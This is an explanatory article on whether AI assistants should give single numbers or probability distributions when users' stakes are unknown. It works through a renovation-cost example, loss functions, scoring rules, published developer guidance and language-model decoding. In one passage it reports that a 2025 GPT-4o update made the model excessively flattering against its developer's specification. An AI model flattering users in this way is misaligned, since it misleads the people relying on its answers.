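# Should AI assistants give point answers or distributions when user stakes are unknown?

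## What is an assistant choosing between when it gives a number?

People ask AI assistants, which are chat programs like ChatGPT and Claude built on large language models, for estimates as well as facts, such as what a repair will cost, how long a visa takes, or how likely a flight is to run late. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), who test how well language models forecast numbers in *QuantSightBench*, observe that people already consult these models about future expenses and price changes. The assistant can reply with a point answer, which is one value and no probabilities, or report some or all of its predictive distribution, which is the probability it gives to each possible value.

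The choice matters because the best single value to report depends on how much different errors would harm the person acting on it, which an assistant usually does not know. A figure that serves one user well can mislead another who asked the same question.

### A renovation estimate

Suppose a user asks what a renovation will cost, and the assistant's predictive distribution is lognormal, with a median of $20,000 and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5. Lognormal means that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. In dollars the curve is lopsided, since the cost cannot fall below zero but can be far above the median. One standard deviation on the log scale multiplies or divides the cost by about 1.65, so the assistant gives roughly a two-in-three chance to a cost between $12,100 and $33,000.

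Three people send this question in the same words.

- An estimator works for a firm that scores its staff on the square of their error. A miss of $2,000 counts four times as much as a miss of $1,000, and the direction of the miss makes no difference.
- A borrower has to fix the size of a loan before work starts. Every dollar by which the estimate falls short costs four times as much as a dollar by which it overshoots, because topping up the loan halfway through the job is expensive.
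- A landlord has a budget of $21,000 and only needs to know whether the cost will exceed it.

The estimator does best with a figure of about $22,700 and the borrower with about $30,500, while the landlord needs only the probability of exceeding the budget, which is 46%. The assistant's belief is the same in all three cases. The estimator's figure would mislead the landlord because it is above the $21,000 budget, although the job is more likely than not to cost less than that.

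### Losses, probabilities and scores

A loss function is a rule for how much a user loses, given the answer they acted on and the outcome. Suppose the answer is $20,000 and the final bill is $28,000. The estimator has squared loss, so the $8,000 miss counts as 64 million. The borrower has asymmetric loss, so the shortfall counts as 4 × 8,000, or 32,000. The landlord has directional loss, so the answer counts as a miss because it fell on the wrong side of the budget, regardless of the size of the gap. If the bill had been $12,000, the estimator would still have lost 64 million, but the borrower would have lost only 8,000 and the landlord nothing.

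The renovation's cost is unknown when the assistant replies, so the assistant can compare answers only by their expected loss, which is the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the renovation will cost either $12,000 or $28,000, with equal probability. If the borrower acts on $20,000, the expected loss is half of $8,000 plus half of $32,000, or $20,000. If the borrower acts on $28,000, it is half of $16,000 plus half of zero, or $8,000. The higher answer is better only because underestimating costs the borrower more than overestimating, not because the assistant has learned anything new about the renovation.

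A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability. The median is the 50% quantile. For the renovation, each quantile equals $20,000 × e^(0.5z), where z is the matching point on the standard bell curve. The 90% quantile (z = 1.28) is about $38,000, and the 10% quantile (z = −1.28) is about $10,500.

A user cannot inspect an assistant's probabilities directly but can compare them with events over many questions. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an assistant gives many jobs a 46% chance of going over budget, about 46% of them should do so. A single renovation can hardly show that 46% was wrong, whether or not it goes over budget. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 46% of all jobs in a town go over budget, an assistant that tells every customer 46% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a risky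 job from a safe one. Its forecasts lack sharpness, which is how narrow or decisive a forecast is.

Researchers grade single forecasts, and train models on the grades, using scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Qin and Andriushchenko give the usual definition of a proper scoring rule, which is one where the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports its true belief. The simplest example, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

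Say the assistant believes that an event has a probability of 0.7, and it is wondering what probability q to state. Its expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

which rearranges to (q − 0.7)² + 0.21. The squared term can never be negative and vanishes only at q = 0.7, so honesty gives the best possible expectation, 0.21. Rounding up to 0.9 gives 0.25, as does retreating to 0.5, and claiming certainty gives 0.30.

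Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the gap itself rather than its square, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. The honest forecaster would then expect a penalty of 0.42, and the one who claims certainty would expect 0.30. A developer who trained a model on that score would be rewarding it for exaggerating.

### Amounts, and answers that are right or wrong

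The cost of a renovation is a quantity, so almost any point answer will be wrong to the dollar, and what matters is the size and direction of the error. An answer to "Do I need a permit to move this wall?", however, is either right or wrong. For this kind of question, the predictive distribution is a few options with a probability for each, and often only the probability that the leading answer is right matters. The assistant has to decide whether to state that answer plainly, hedge it or withhold it.

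Stakes also determine a user's risk threshold, which is the lowest probability that an answer is right at which the user would rather have it than no answer. The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 80% if the harm is four times the good.

Some published guidance is written mainly for this kind of question. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the possible results of a reply from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). This ranking is sensible for the permit question, but it can't set a risk threshold because it leaves out how much worse each result is than the one before it. The renovation estimate doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. If the assistant says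 $20,000 and the bill is $23,000, whether the answer was right depends on who asked. The estimator would probably be content, but the borrower would be $3,000 short, and the landlord would have gone over budget after relying on a figure that seemed to fit within it.

A threshold turns a question about a quantity into a true-or-false question. The cost is a quantity, but "the cost will exceed $21,000" is either true or false. This is why one probability is enough for the landlord but would be of little help to the borrower.

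### The replies open to the assistant

With the renovation belief fixed, the assistant can still answer in quite different ways.

| Reply | What the user would read | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One number | "About $20,000." | How far off it may be, and which summary of the distribution it is |
| A number with a range | "About $20,000, with an 80% chance of falling between $10,500 and $38,000." | The probabilities inside and outside the range |
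| Several quantiles | "10%: $10,500. 25%: $14,300. 50%: $20,000. 75%: $28,000. 90%: $38,000." | The detail between the listed points, and which of them to act on |
| A threshold probability | "There is a 46% chance that it costs more than $21,000." | Everything about the cost except its chance of passing that line |
| A question back | "Do you have a fixed budget, and what happens if the estimate is too low?" | The estimate itself, until the user replies |

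A user who sees only "about $20,000" cannot tell whether the assistant chose the median, the mean or the most likely value. Here it is the median, but an assistant with the same belief could defend the mean, $22,700, or the most likely value, $15,600.

Ranges have a similar weakness when they are given without a probability. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and its width depends heavily on that probability. Under the renovation belief, the interval is $14,300 to $28,000 at 50% and $8,800 to $45,500 at 90%. If an assistant writes only "somewhere between $14,000 and $28,000", the cost is as likely to fall outside that range as inside it, but many readers would take it for the full span of plausible costs.

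A threshold probability is compact and directly usable, but the assistant has to know the threshold. It might find out by asking the user, but this adds a delay and takes some effort from a user who may not have thought about the matter.

### What developers ask of their models

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asked the assistant to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The assistant was to consider how uncertain it was and how a wrong answer might harm the user, from embarrassment to serious financial or physical harm. By default, it was to use conversational wording ("I think", "it might be") and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or the application's developer asked for them. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI wanted approximate terms and round numbers, with ranges where appropriate. In one example, about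 the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" were acceptable, but 127 was a violation.

An assistant that followed these rules would tell all three users that the renovation costs around $20,000, perhaps adding a range. It would not volunteer the 46% that the landlord needs, or say how likely the cost is to fall within the range, which leaves the range's meaning unclear. This restraint has some merit, since a percentage from a badly calibrated model seems more reliable than it is. The instruction to consider the consequences of a wrong answer is harder to follow, because the assistant does not know them. OpenAI partly recognised this difficulty when it listed not knowing how the user might act on the information as a source of uncertainty.

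The same edition asked the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking a clarifying question. Unless those consequences would be too serious or the task was too unclear, it should make an attempt and say what further information would help. Asked about colleges in Rochester, for example, it should assume the user means the city in New York, answer, and mention that there are other Rochesters. Similarly, for the renovation, it would give a figure and invite the user to name a budget. But a wrong assumption about the user's loss function is harder to correct than one about the city. A user from Minnesota would see at once that the list is about the wrong Rochester, but the borrower couldn't tell from "around $20,000" that the figure has an even chance of being too low.

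OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both values seem to favour telling the landlord the odds. OpenAI also changed some defaults and retired much of its detailed style guidance, so the 2025 rule on percentages is evidence of the company's policy at that date, but not necessarily of its policy now.

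In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new edition similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. On his reading, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can and seek clarification as needed. For the renovation, that might mean giving an estimate and a range, and offering to work out the chance of exceeding any budget the user has. The new edition also has a subsection on context that, according to Newsroom America, explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people intend. An assistant that remembered the landlord's $21,000 from last week could give the chance of exceeding that amount without asking.

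Anthropic, which makes Claude, has written a constitution for its models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Emphasizing character leaves more of the choice between a single number and a range to the model's judgement than a rule about percentages does.

Published guidance only imperfectly predicts what users see. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' specifications, cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model excessively flattering although the Spec discouraged this.

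Product decisions can also have competing aims. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 partly to cut unnecessary caveats, and in August it added a section to the Spec headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The two aims are compatible as long as nobody mistakes a range for a caveat. "$10,500 to $38,000, with 80% probability" is shorter and far more informative than a paragraph of warnings about how much renovations vary.

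Qin and Andriushchenko note that models like GPT-5.1 spontaneously reply with an interval instead of a single figure when forecasting quantities such as the population of Montreal in 2027. They offer this as an illustration and don't report how often it happens, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026. Still, it suggests that language models don't always default to point answers. Whether users can rely on such ranges depends on their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. When the same researchers asked 11 models for 90% intervals, every model's coverage was below 90%.

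## Which single number is best for which loss?

An assistant that replies with one number is summarizing its whole predictive distribution. Statisticians call such a summary a functional. Examples include the mean, the median, other quantiles and the mode (the most likely value). If the user's loss function is known, the best functional to report is the one that minimizes expected loss, which takes only a few lines to derive for common loss functions.

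### From the loss to the answer

Take the estimator first, whose loss is the square of the error. Write Y for the unknown cost, m for its mean and x for the number the assistant reports. The error Y − x is the sum of (Y − m) and (m − x). Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which averages out to zero because Y − m does, and this leaves

expected squared loss = variance of Y + (x − m)²

The choice of x does not affect the variance, and the second term is zero only when x = m. The best answer is therefore the mean, which for the renovation is $20,000 × e^(0.5²/2), or about $22,700. It is higher than the median because a few very expensive jobs pull up the average.

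Absolute loss is the size of the error in dollars, whether the answer is too high or too low. Raising the answer by a dollar reduces the error by a dollar if the cost is above the answer, and increases it by a dollar otherwise. Raising the answer therefore reduces the expected loss as long as the cost is more likely to be above the answer than below it, so the best answer is the median, $20,000.

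The same argument works for the borrower, with unequal stakes. Let c_under be the loss per dollar when the answer is too low, c_over the loss per dollar when it is too high, and F(x) the probability that the cost is at most x. One more dollar on the answer saves c_under with probability 1 − F(x) and wastes c_over with probability F(x). The two balance when c_over × F(x) = c_under × (1 − F(x)), which rearranges to

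F(x) = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

For the borrower this is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so the best answer is the 80% quantile, $20,000 × e^(0.5 × 0.8416), or about $30,500. The borrower's loss is a pinball loss, which Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) write with a single parameter α in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*. The user loses α for each dollar of shortfall and 1 − α for each dollar of overshoot, and the α quantile minimises the expected loss. Only the ratio of the two rates affects the answer, so a borrower who lost $40 per dollar of shortfall and $10 per dollar of overshoot would want the same $30,500.

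The landlord's loss depends only on whether the answer is above or below the $21,000 budget. An answer below the budget has a 46% chance of being on the wrong side, and an answer above it has a 54% chance. If the two mistakes are equally bad, any number on the likelier side is a best answer, so $5,000 is as good as $20,000. The median is then always a best answer, because its side of the budget has at least half the probability. The mean can fall on the less likely side, as it does here at $22,700.

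Under zero-one loss, every wrong answer gets the same penalty, so the best answer from a short list of options is the mode. When the answer is a cost measured to the dollar, each exact value is very unlikely, so *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) states the result with a tolerance. If an answer counts as right when it is within c dollars of the outcome, the best answer is the midpoint of the interval of width 2c that holds the most probability. As c shrinks, that midpoint approaches the mode, which is about $15,600 for the renovation. With a tolerance of $5,000, the best answer is about $16,400, which has a 42% chance of counting as right, compared with 39% for the median.

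The best estimate also depends on how users express their tolerance for error. Gneiting cites a proposal from survival analysis, the study of how long patients live, to count a predicted lifetime as accurate if the true lifetime is between half and twice the prediction. Under that rule, the median is again the best renovation estimate because the belief is symmetric on the log scale.

Businesses often grade forecasts by absolute percentage error, which is the size of the miss divided by the outcome. Gneiting collects three surveys, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used it. A $5,000 miss counts more on a cheap job than on an expensive one, so the best answer falls below the median. For the renovation it is about $15,600, which equals the mode because the belief is lognormal. If the business divides by the forecast instead of the outcome, the best answer rises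 to about $25,700.

### What a mismatched number costs

The borrower's expected loss from acting on someone else's number, x, depends on the expected shortfall, S, which is the average amount by which the cost, Y, exceeds x (counting zero when it doesn't). Overshoot minus shortfall is always x − Y, so the expected overshoot is S + x − m, where m is the mean cost. The borrower's expected loss is four times the expected shortfall plus the expected overshoot, or 5S + x − m.

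For a lognormal belief with this spread, S = m × Φ(0.5 − z) − x × Φ(−z), where z is the answer's position on the standard bell curve and Φ gives the share of the curve's area to the left of a point. At the median, z is 0, so S = 22,663 × 0.6915 − 20,000 × 0.5, or $5,671. The same formula gives S for the other answers.

| Answer | z | Expected shortfall | Expected overshoot | Borrower's expected loss |
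|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, $20,000 | 0 | $5,671 | $3,008 | $25,690 |
| Mean, $22,663 | 0.25 | $4,474 | $4,474 | $22,370 |
| 80% quantile, $30,464 | 0.84 | $2,209 | $10,010 | $18,846 |

The borrower's expected loss is about 36% higher if they act on the median instead of the 80% quantile, and about 19% higher if they act on the mean. The mean balances the average shortfall against the average overshoot, which is of little use to someone for whom a shortfall is four times as bad as an overshoot.

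The next table gives the same comparison for the other losses. Each entry is the extra expected loss over the best answer for that column.

| Answer | Squared loss (estimator) | Absolute loss | 4:1 pinball loss (borrower) | Directional loss (landlord) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, $15,600 | 34% | 10% | 83% | 0% |
| Median, $20,000 | 5% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Mean, $22,700 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 17% |
| 80% quantile, $30,500 | 42% | 41% | 0% | 17% |

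Confusing the mean with the median does little harm to users for whom overestimates and underestimates are equally bad. The large losses occur when errors in one direction are much worse than errors in the other. No single number in the table suits every user. Even the median, which seems like a safe default, serves the borrower badly.

The figures also depend on how uncertain the assistant is. With a log-scale standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the mode would be $19,800, the mean $20,100 and the 80% quantile $21,800. For a job this well understood, "about $20,000" would be good enough for most users, though perhaps not for one with a budget of $21,000.

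### Decisions with two options

Often the user needs the number only to decide whether to take a precaution. Suppose the landlord can pay $1,500 now for a standby credit line, which would prevent $5,000 in delay costs and penalties if the job exceeds the budget.

Let p be the probability of exceeding the budget, C the cost of the precaution and L the loss it avoids. Without the precaution the expected loss is p × L, and with it the landlord pays C for certain. The precaution is worth taking when C is less than p × L, that is, when

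p > C / L

Any loss that the precaution cannot prevent appears on both sides and cancels out. Here the ratio is 30% and p is 46%, so the landlord should pay for the credit line, although the job will probably stay within budget. If the credit line cost $3,000, the ratio would be 60% and the landlord should decline it. Meteorologists have long used this cost-loss model to judge forecasts. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, which argues for evaluating forecasts more closely in terms of decisions, notes that standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mention the idea.

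The rule can also be stated in quantiles. A probability above 30% of exceeding $21,000 means the same as a 70% quantile above $21,000, and for the renovation that quantile is about $26,000. Ehm and colleagues derive the general version from a bet on whether an outcome will exceed a threshold. The bettor should enter exactly when a particular quantile, fixed by the stake and the winnings, is above the threshold. The landlord's earlier problem, in which both mistakes cost the same, is the special case where C is half of L and the quantile is the median. An unneeded precaution then wastes C, and skipping a needed one costs an extra L − C, which equals C.

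The rule assumes that the loss is a fixed sum once the cost passes the threshold. Suppose a contractor offers to do the job for a fixed $21,000, and the alternative is to pay the actual cost. Now every dollar above or below $21,000 counts. A landlord who wants to minimise expected spending should compare the offer with the mean, $22,700, and accept it, even though the job has a 54% chance of costing less than the offer. So an assistant that knows only the user's threshold can't tell which single number to compare with it.

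### Scores that fit the question

Anyone who grades point answers faces the same problem in reverse. They choose a scoring function S(x, y), the penalty for reporting x when the outcome is y, and that choice determines which report does best. Gneiting calls a scoring function consistent for a functional if, for every predictive distribution in an agreed class, reporting the functional's value t gives an expected penalty no higher than reporting any other number x:

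E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

A scoring function is strictly consistent for a functional if only the functional's value minimizes the expected score. A functional is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it, so a grader can reward forecasters for reporting it honestly. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean when the variance is finite, and pinball loss is strictly consistent for a quantile. Other scores also fit the mean. Gneiting credits Leonard Savage with showing in 1971 that, under mild conditions, the scores that fit the mean are those of the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where φ is convex. Setting φ(y) = y² gives squared error.

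Some natural summaries are not elicitable. One is conditional value-at-risk, a popular risk measure in finance that gives the average outcome within a stated worst share of cases. A homeowner might ask for it by saying, "If this turns out to be one of the expensive ones, what will it cost on average?"

No score is strictly consistent for the average of the more expensive half of possible costs, as a small example shows. Job A costs exactly $10,000. Job B costs $8,000 with probability 3/4 and $12,000 with probability 1/4. The more expensive half averages $10,000 for either job, so under a strictly consistent score, $10,000 would minimise the expected penalty for each. It would then also minimise the expected penalty when the job is equally likely to be A or B, because that penalty is the average of the other two. But in that case the more expensive half averages $10,500, so the score would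 not be strictly consistent.

Gneiting ran a simulation to show how badly a mismatched score can rank forecasters. The task is to predict a volatile asset's value one day ahead. Each value is the square of a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's variance depends on the previous day's draw and variance. A statistician knows the process and the day's variance, and reports the true mean. The long-run average is 1, but an optimist says 5 every day and a pessimist says 0.05. Gneiting adds "Mr. Bayes", who has the statistician's knowledge but reports whichever functional is best for the score in use. The average scores below cover 100,000 forecasts, and lower is better.

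| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

On absolute error, the pessimist, who always gives the same forecast, scores 0.96 and narrowly beats the informed statistician, who scores 0.97. The statistician's beliefs are correct, but the statistician reports the mean, and the median is the best forecast under this score. The two differ because squares of bell-curve draws are skewed. About 68% of them fall below their mean, and their median is only 0.455 times the mean. Mr. Bayes reports the median and scores 0.86. The last two columns divide the error by the outcome and by the forecast. Outcomes close to zero make the percentage errors enormous,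 so Mr. Bayes gets the best score by always reporting a number barely above zero, which would be useless for estimating the asset's value.

A benchmark that ranks language models by mean absolute error could make the same mistake with a model that reports means. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the scoring function in advance or naming the functional they should report. A user who asks "What will my renovation cost?" does neither, so the assistant has to guess the user's loss function or minimise the average loss across the loss functions it thinks users have.

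### What professional forecasters report, and what pays

Surveys make equally vague requests of human experts, asking for a prediction, or their best prediction, without defining "best". To find out what experts give in reply, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, compared each forecaster's point prediction with the same forecaster's probability distribution. They used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists supply both for growth and inflation.

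Most of the point predictions were close to the middle of the distribution, whether measured by the mean, the median or the mode. The exceptions tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the forecasters' own probabilities did. This could reflect an asymmetric loss, such as a greater dislike of seeming gloomy, or carelessness in converting a distribution into a number. A reader who sees only the point prediction cannot tell which, although a long record of predictions and outcomes would help to identify which functional of the distribution a forecaster reports.

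A forecast's value also depends on how well the number fits its use. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising firms pay for professional forecasts even when a naive model does about as well on standard error measures. They measured the profits that forecasts could generate and found that these were only very weakly related to the usual error statistics. According to Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, the forecasts were of interest rates on US Treasury bills, and the correlation between profit and root mean squared error was not significant and often had the wrong sign. Profit did correlate significantly with directional accuracy, which is how often a forecast correctly predicts a rise or a fall.

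The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives an extreme example of how this can happen. A series rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster predicts a fall of 0.5 each time and misses by 1, while another predicts a rise of 100.5 and misses by 100. A trader who only has to decide whether to buy or sell should follow the second, who gets the direction right. The trader faces much the same decision as the landlord, with today's price in place of the budget.

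Dorfman and McIntosh added a test using hog prices. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, they traded one futures contract based on whichever of three forecast sources had done best over the previous year. Choosing the source with the lowest mean squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter. Choosing the one with the highest past profit earned an average of $669, and adjusting past profit for risk earned between $669 and $911, depending on the trader's caution. But quarterly profits had a standard deviation of over $2,000, so an average over 64 quarters is uncertain by roughly $260, and the ranking could be partly luck.

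*Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) finds that, across 45 currency pairs, profit is more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the error. It also points out that a correct direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. A trader who gets nine small movements right and one large one wrong can easily lose money overall. The mean therefore matters as well as the odds of a rise or fall, because the trader's gains depend on the size of each movement, as they do for the landlord with a fixed-price offer.

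### What a language model's single answer stands for

A language model writes a number as a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text such as a digit or a group of digits. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoding method picks one. Multiplying the probabilities along the sequence gives the probability of the whole number, so the model has a predictive distribution over the numbers it could write. The decoding method determines what the user sees of that distribution.

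Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step to approximate the most probable answer. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, point out that this suits zero-one loss but can be a poor choice for other losses. In their example, a model given a product review assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to ratings of one, three and five stars. The mode is five stars, the mean is 3.2, and the median is three, which is the best answer for absolute error.

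Greedy decoding can miss the mode. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to "20,000" and 0.2 each to "17,000", "18,000" and "19,000", and writes one digit at a time. The first digit has a 0.6 probability of being 1 and a 0.4 probability of being 2, so greedy decoding writes 1 and ends up with an answer half as probable as "20,000". Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, therefore treat the greedy output, the mean and the median as three separate targets. They trained small networks to predict each one from the internal activity of Llama-2-7B, an openly available model, after it had read a series of numbers and before it wrote the next. For series scaled between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.006 for both the mean and the median, and 0.015 for the greedy output. They suggest the greedy output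 was harder to predict because it is a by-product of writing token by token and not an explicit function of the model's distribution.

Random sampling picks each token with the probability the model gives it, so the resulting sequence is an exact draw from the model's distribution, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A single draw is not a functional of that distribution, because the same distribution can yield a different number each time. If the model's distribution for the renovation matched the running example, half of the draws would fall outside the range from $14,300 to $28,000. Acting on a single draw would give the estimator twice the minimum expected loss, because the variance of the draw adds to the variance of the cost. The borrower's expected loss would be 66% above the minimum. Lowering the temperature setting concentrates probability on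 the more likely tokens, which reduces this variation and moves the output towards the greedy one.

A developer can report a chosen functional by drawing many answers from the model and summarising them, using the average for squared loss, the median for absolute loss, or the 80% quantile for the borrower. Lukasik and colleagues tested the first two with 16 samples from Google's PaLM-2 models. When the models rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, averaging cut the root mean squared error from 1.078 under greedy decoding to 1.028 for the smallest model, and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. When they predicted review ratings, taking the median cut the mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model, but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. The larger models sometimes spread their probability less widely, so the functionals can differ less. Ratings have a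 narrow scale, though, and the choice could matter much more for a skewed quantity like a renovation's cost.

Summarising samples has its own drawbacks. *RELISH* (2026) notes the extra computation, and Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, warn that a model may have a tiny chance of writing an extremely large number, which can sway the mean. If 15 samples are $20,000 and the sixteenth has an extra zero, making it $200,000, the mean is $31,250, while the median is still $20,000.

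In these studies the models mostly produce the number directly. A chat assistant often reasons in text first, and that reasoning may settle on an average, a typical price or a cautious allowance before the assistant writes the figure. The decoding method then affects which line of reasoning the user gets, so the figure may be the mean in one reply and the median in the next. Asking for "a figure with an 80% chance of being enough" tells the assistant that the borrower wants the 80th percentile, but the figure's accuracy still depends on the probabilities used to produce it.

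## Does a full distribution serve every user?

The borrower's best figure depends on the predictive distribution, which the assistant has, and the 4:1 loss, which the borrower knows. An assistant that gives a point answer has to guess the loss. If it reports the whole distribution, the borrower can work out the figure without the assistant needing to know the stakes.

### Who does the calculation

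The user computes the expected loss of each available action under the reported probabilities and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. They apply their loss function only at this step, after the assistant has replied, so one report can serve the estimator, the borrower and the landlord. The action can also be something other than a guess at the cost. *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1997) mentions a user who is deciding how much insurance to buy.

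The most demanding of the argument's several assumptions is that the reported probabilities are correct. The argument also assumes that the user wants the lowest expected loss. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the user can choose a loss function that weights some errors much more heavily than others. For example, if a large shortfall would bankrupt a borrower, the borrower can assign it an enormous loss. But some risk-averse users want a guarantee against bad cases more than a good average. A prediction set, which lists the outcomes to guard against, may suit them better.

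The user must also be able to do the calculation. A borrower who has never heard of quantiles is unlikely to find the best loan size from a list of probabilities without help. Finally, the user's action must not change the outcome being predicted. If the landlord tells the contractor about the $21,000 budget, a bill just under $21,000 probably becomes more likely, and the reported distribution no longer applies.

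### Right and wrong distributions

If the forecast distribution is correct, the best action under it has the lowest true expected loss, so no other forecast could lead the user to an action with a lower one. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, conclude that every user weakly prefers the true distribution, regardless of loss function.

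"True" here means true given some body of information. A builder who has walked through the house and an assistant that knows only its floor area can both have true distributions. If the builder knows everything the assistant does, the builder's forecast is at least as good for everyone. Diebold and colleagues point out that if each knows something the other does not, we can say little in general about which forecast is better.

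Wrong distributions have no such universal ranking. Diebold and colleagues prove this with an example in which the outcome follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One user estimates the outcome and the other estimates its square, both with squared loss, so the correct answers are 0 and 1. A forecast with the right mean but a standard deviation of 2 gives them 0 and 4. A forecast with the right standard deviation but a mean of 1 gives them 1 and 2. The first user therefore prefers the forecast that is too wide, and the second prefers the one that is off-centre.

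The same thing happens with the renovation. Suppose the true distribution has a median of $20,000 and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5. One faulty report is too narrow, with the right median but a standard deviation of 0.3, and another is shifted, with the right standard deviation but a median of $23,000.

| User | Acting on the narrow report | Acting on the shifted report |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | $20,900, 2% above the lowest expected loss | $26,100, 8% above |
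| Borrower | $25,700, 6% above | $35,000, 4% above |
| Landlord | 44% chance of exceeding $21,000, the right side of even | 57% chance, the wrong side, 17% above |

The borrower does better with the shifted report, and the other two do better with the narrow one. So a developer choosing between two imperfect models for a mixed group of users can't always find one that is better for everyone.

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, propose a way to measure the disagreement for yes-or-no events. Their "informativeness gap" is the largest advantage that one forecaster offers over another across all decision problems of a standard size. Calculating it in both directions shows the most that any user could lose by getting one forecaster instead of the other. They also show that calibration alone does not determine which forecaster is better. Suppose it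 rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, but every user does at least as well with one who correctly states 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is off by two percentage points on the rest.

### An overconfident report

The narrow report is overconfident, which is a common fault. Its 80% interval runs from $13,600 to $29,400. Those limits are only 0.77 true standard deviations from the median on the log scale, so the interval covers about 56% of outcomes, which makes it a bad forecast when judged by coverage.

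The borrower loses little by acting on this distribution. Its 80% quantile is $25,700, but that amount has a 69% chance of being enough. Choosing it gives the borrower an expected loss of about $20,000, compared with $18,800 for the best answer.

| What the borrower acts on | Figure | Chance that it is enough | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 80% quantile | $30,500 | 80% | 0% |
| 80% quantile, deviation 0.3 | $25,700 | 69% | 6% |
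| True median | $20,000 | 50% | 36% |
| 80% quantile, deviation 1.0 | $46,400 | 95% | 40% |
| 80% quantile, deviation 0.3 and median $15,000 | $19,300 | 47% | 42% |

A badly overconfident distribution is therefore much more useful to this borrower than a perfectly accurate median. This holds for any user with pinball loss, as long as the reported distribution has the right median and its only error is being too narrow. The quantile such a user picks lies between the median and the correct quantile, and expected loss keeps falling from the median to the correct quantile. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) relies on a similar fact about yes-or-no events, that moving a prediction towards the true probability only reduces loss.

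The advantage has limits, as the last two rows of the table show. Excessive caution can be worse than overconfidence. Once the reported deviation exceeds about 0.97, nearly twice the true value, the borrower overshoots so far that the plain median would have been better. A misplaced centre can do the same. If the narrow report has a median below about $15,500, its 80% quantile falls below $20,000, and a borrower with a correct median from another source would do better. (An assistant with that belief would give a point answer of $15,500, though, which would serve the borrower worse still.)

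An overconfidently narrow distribution can also serve a user worse than a point answer if it leads them to drop a safety margin they would otherwise have added. A borrower who hears "about $20,000" and adds a margin of 50% borrows $30,000. Their expected loss is then within 0.1% of the minimum. Any margin between about 29% and 80% does better than trusting the narrow distribution.

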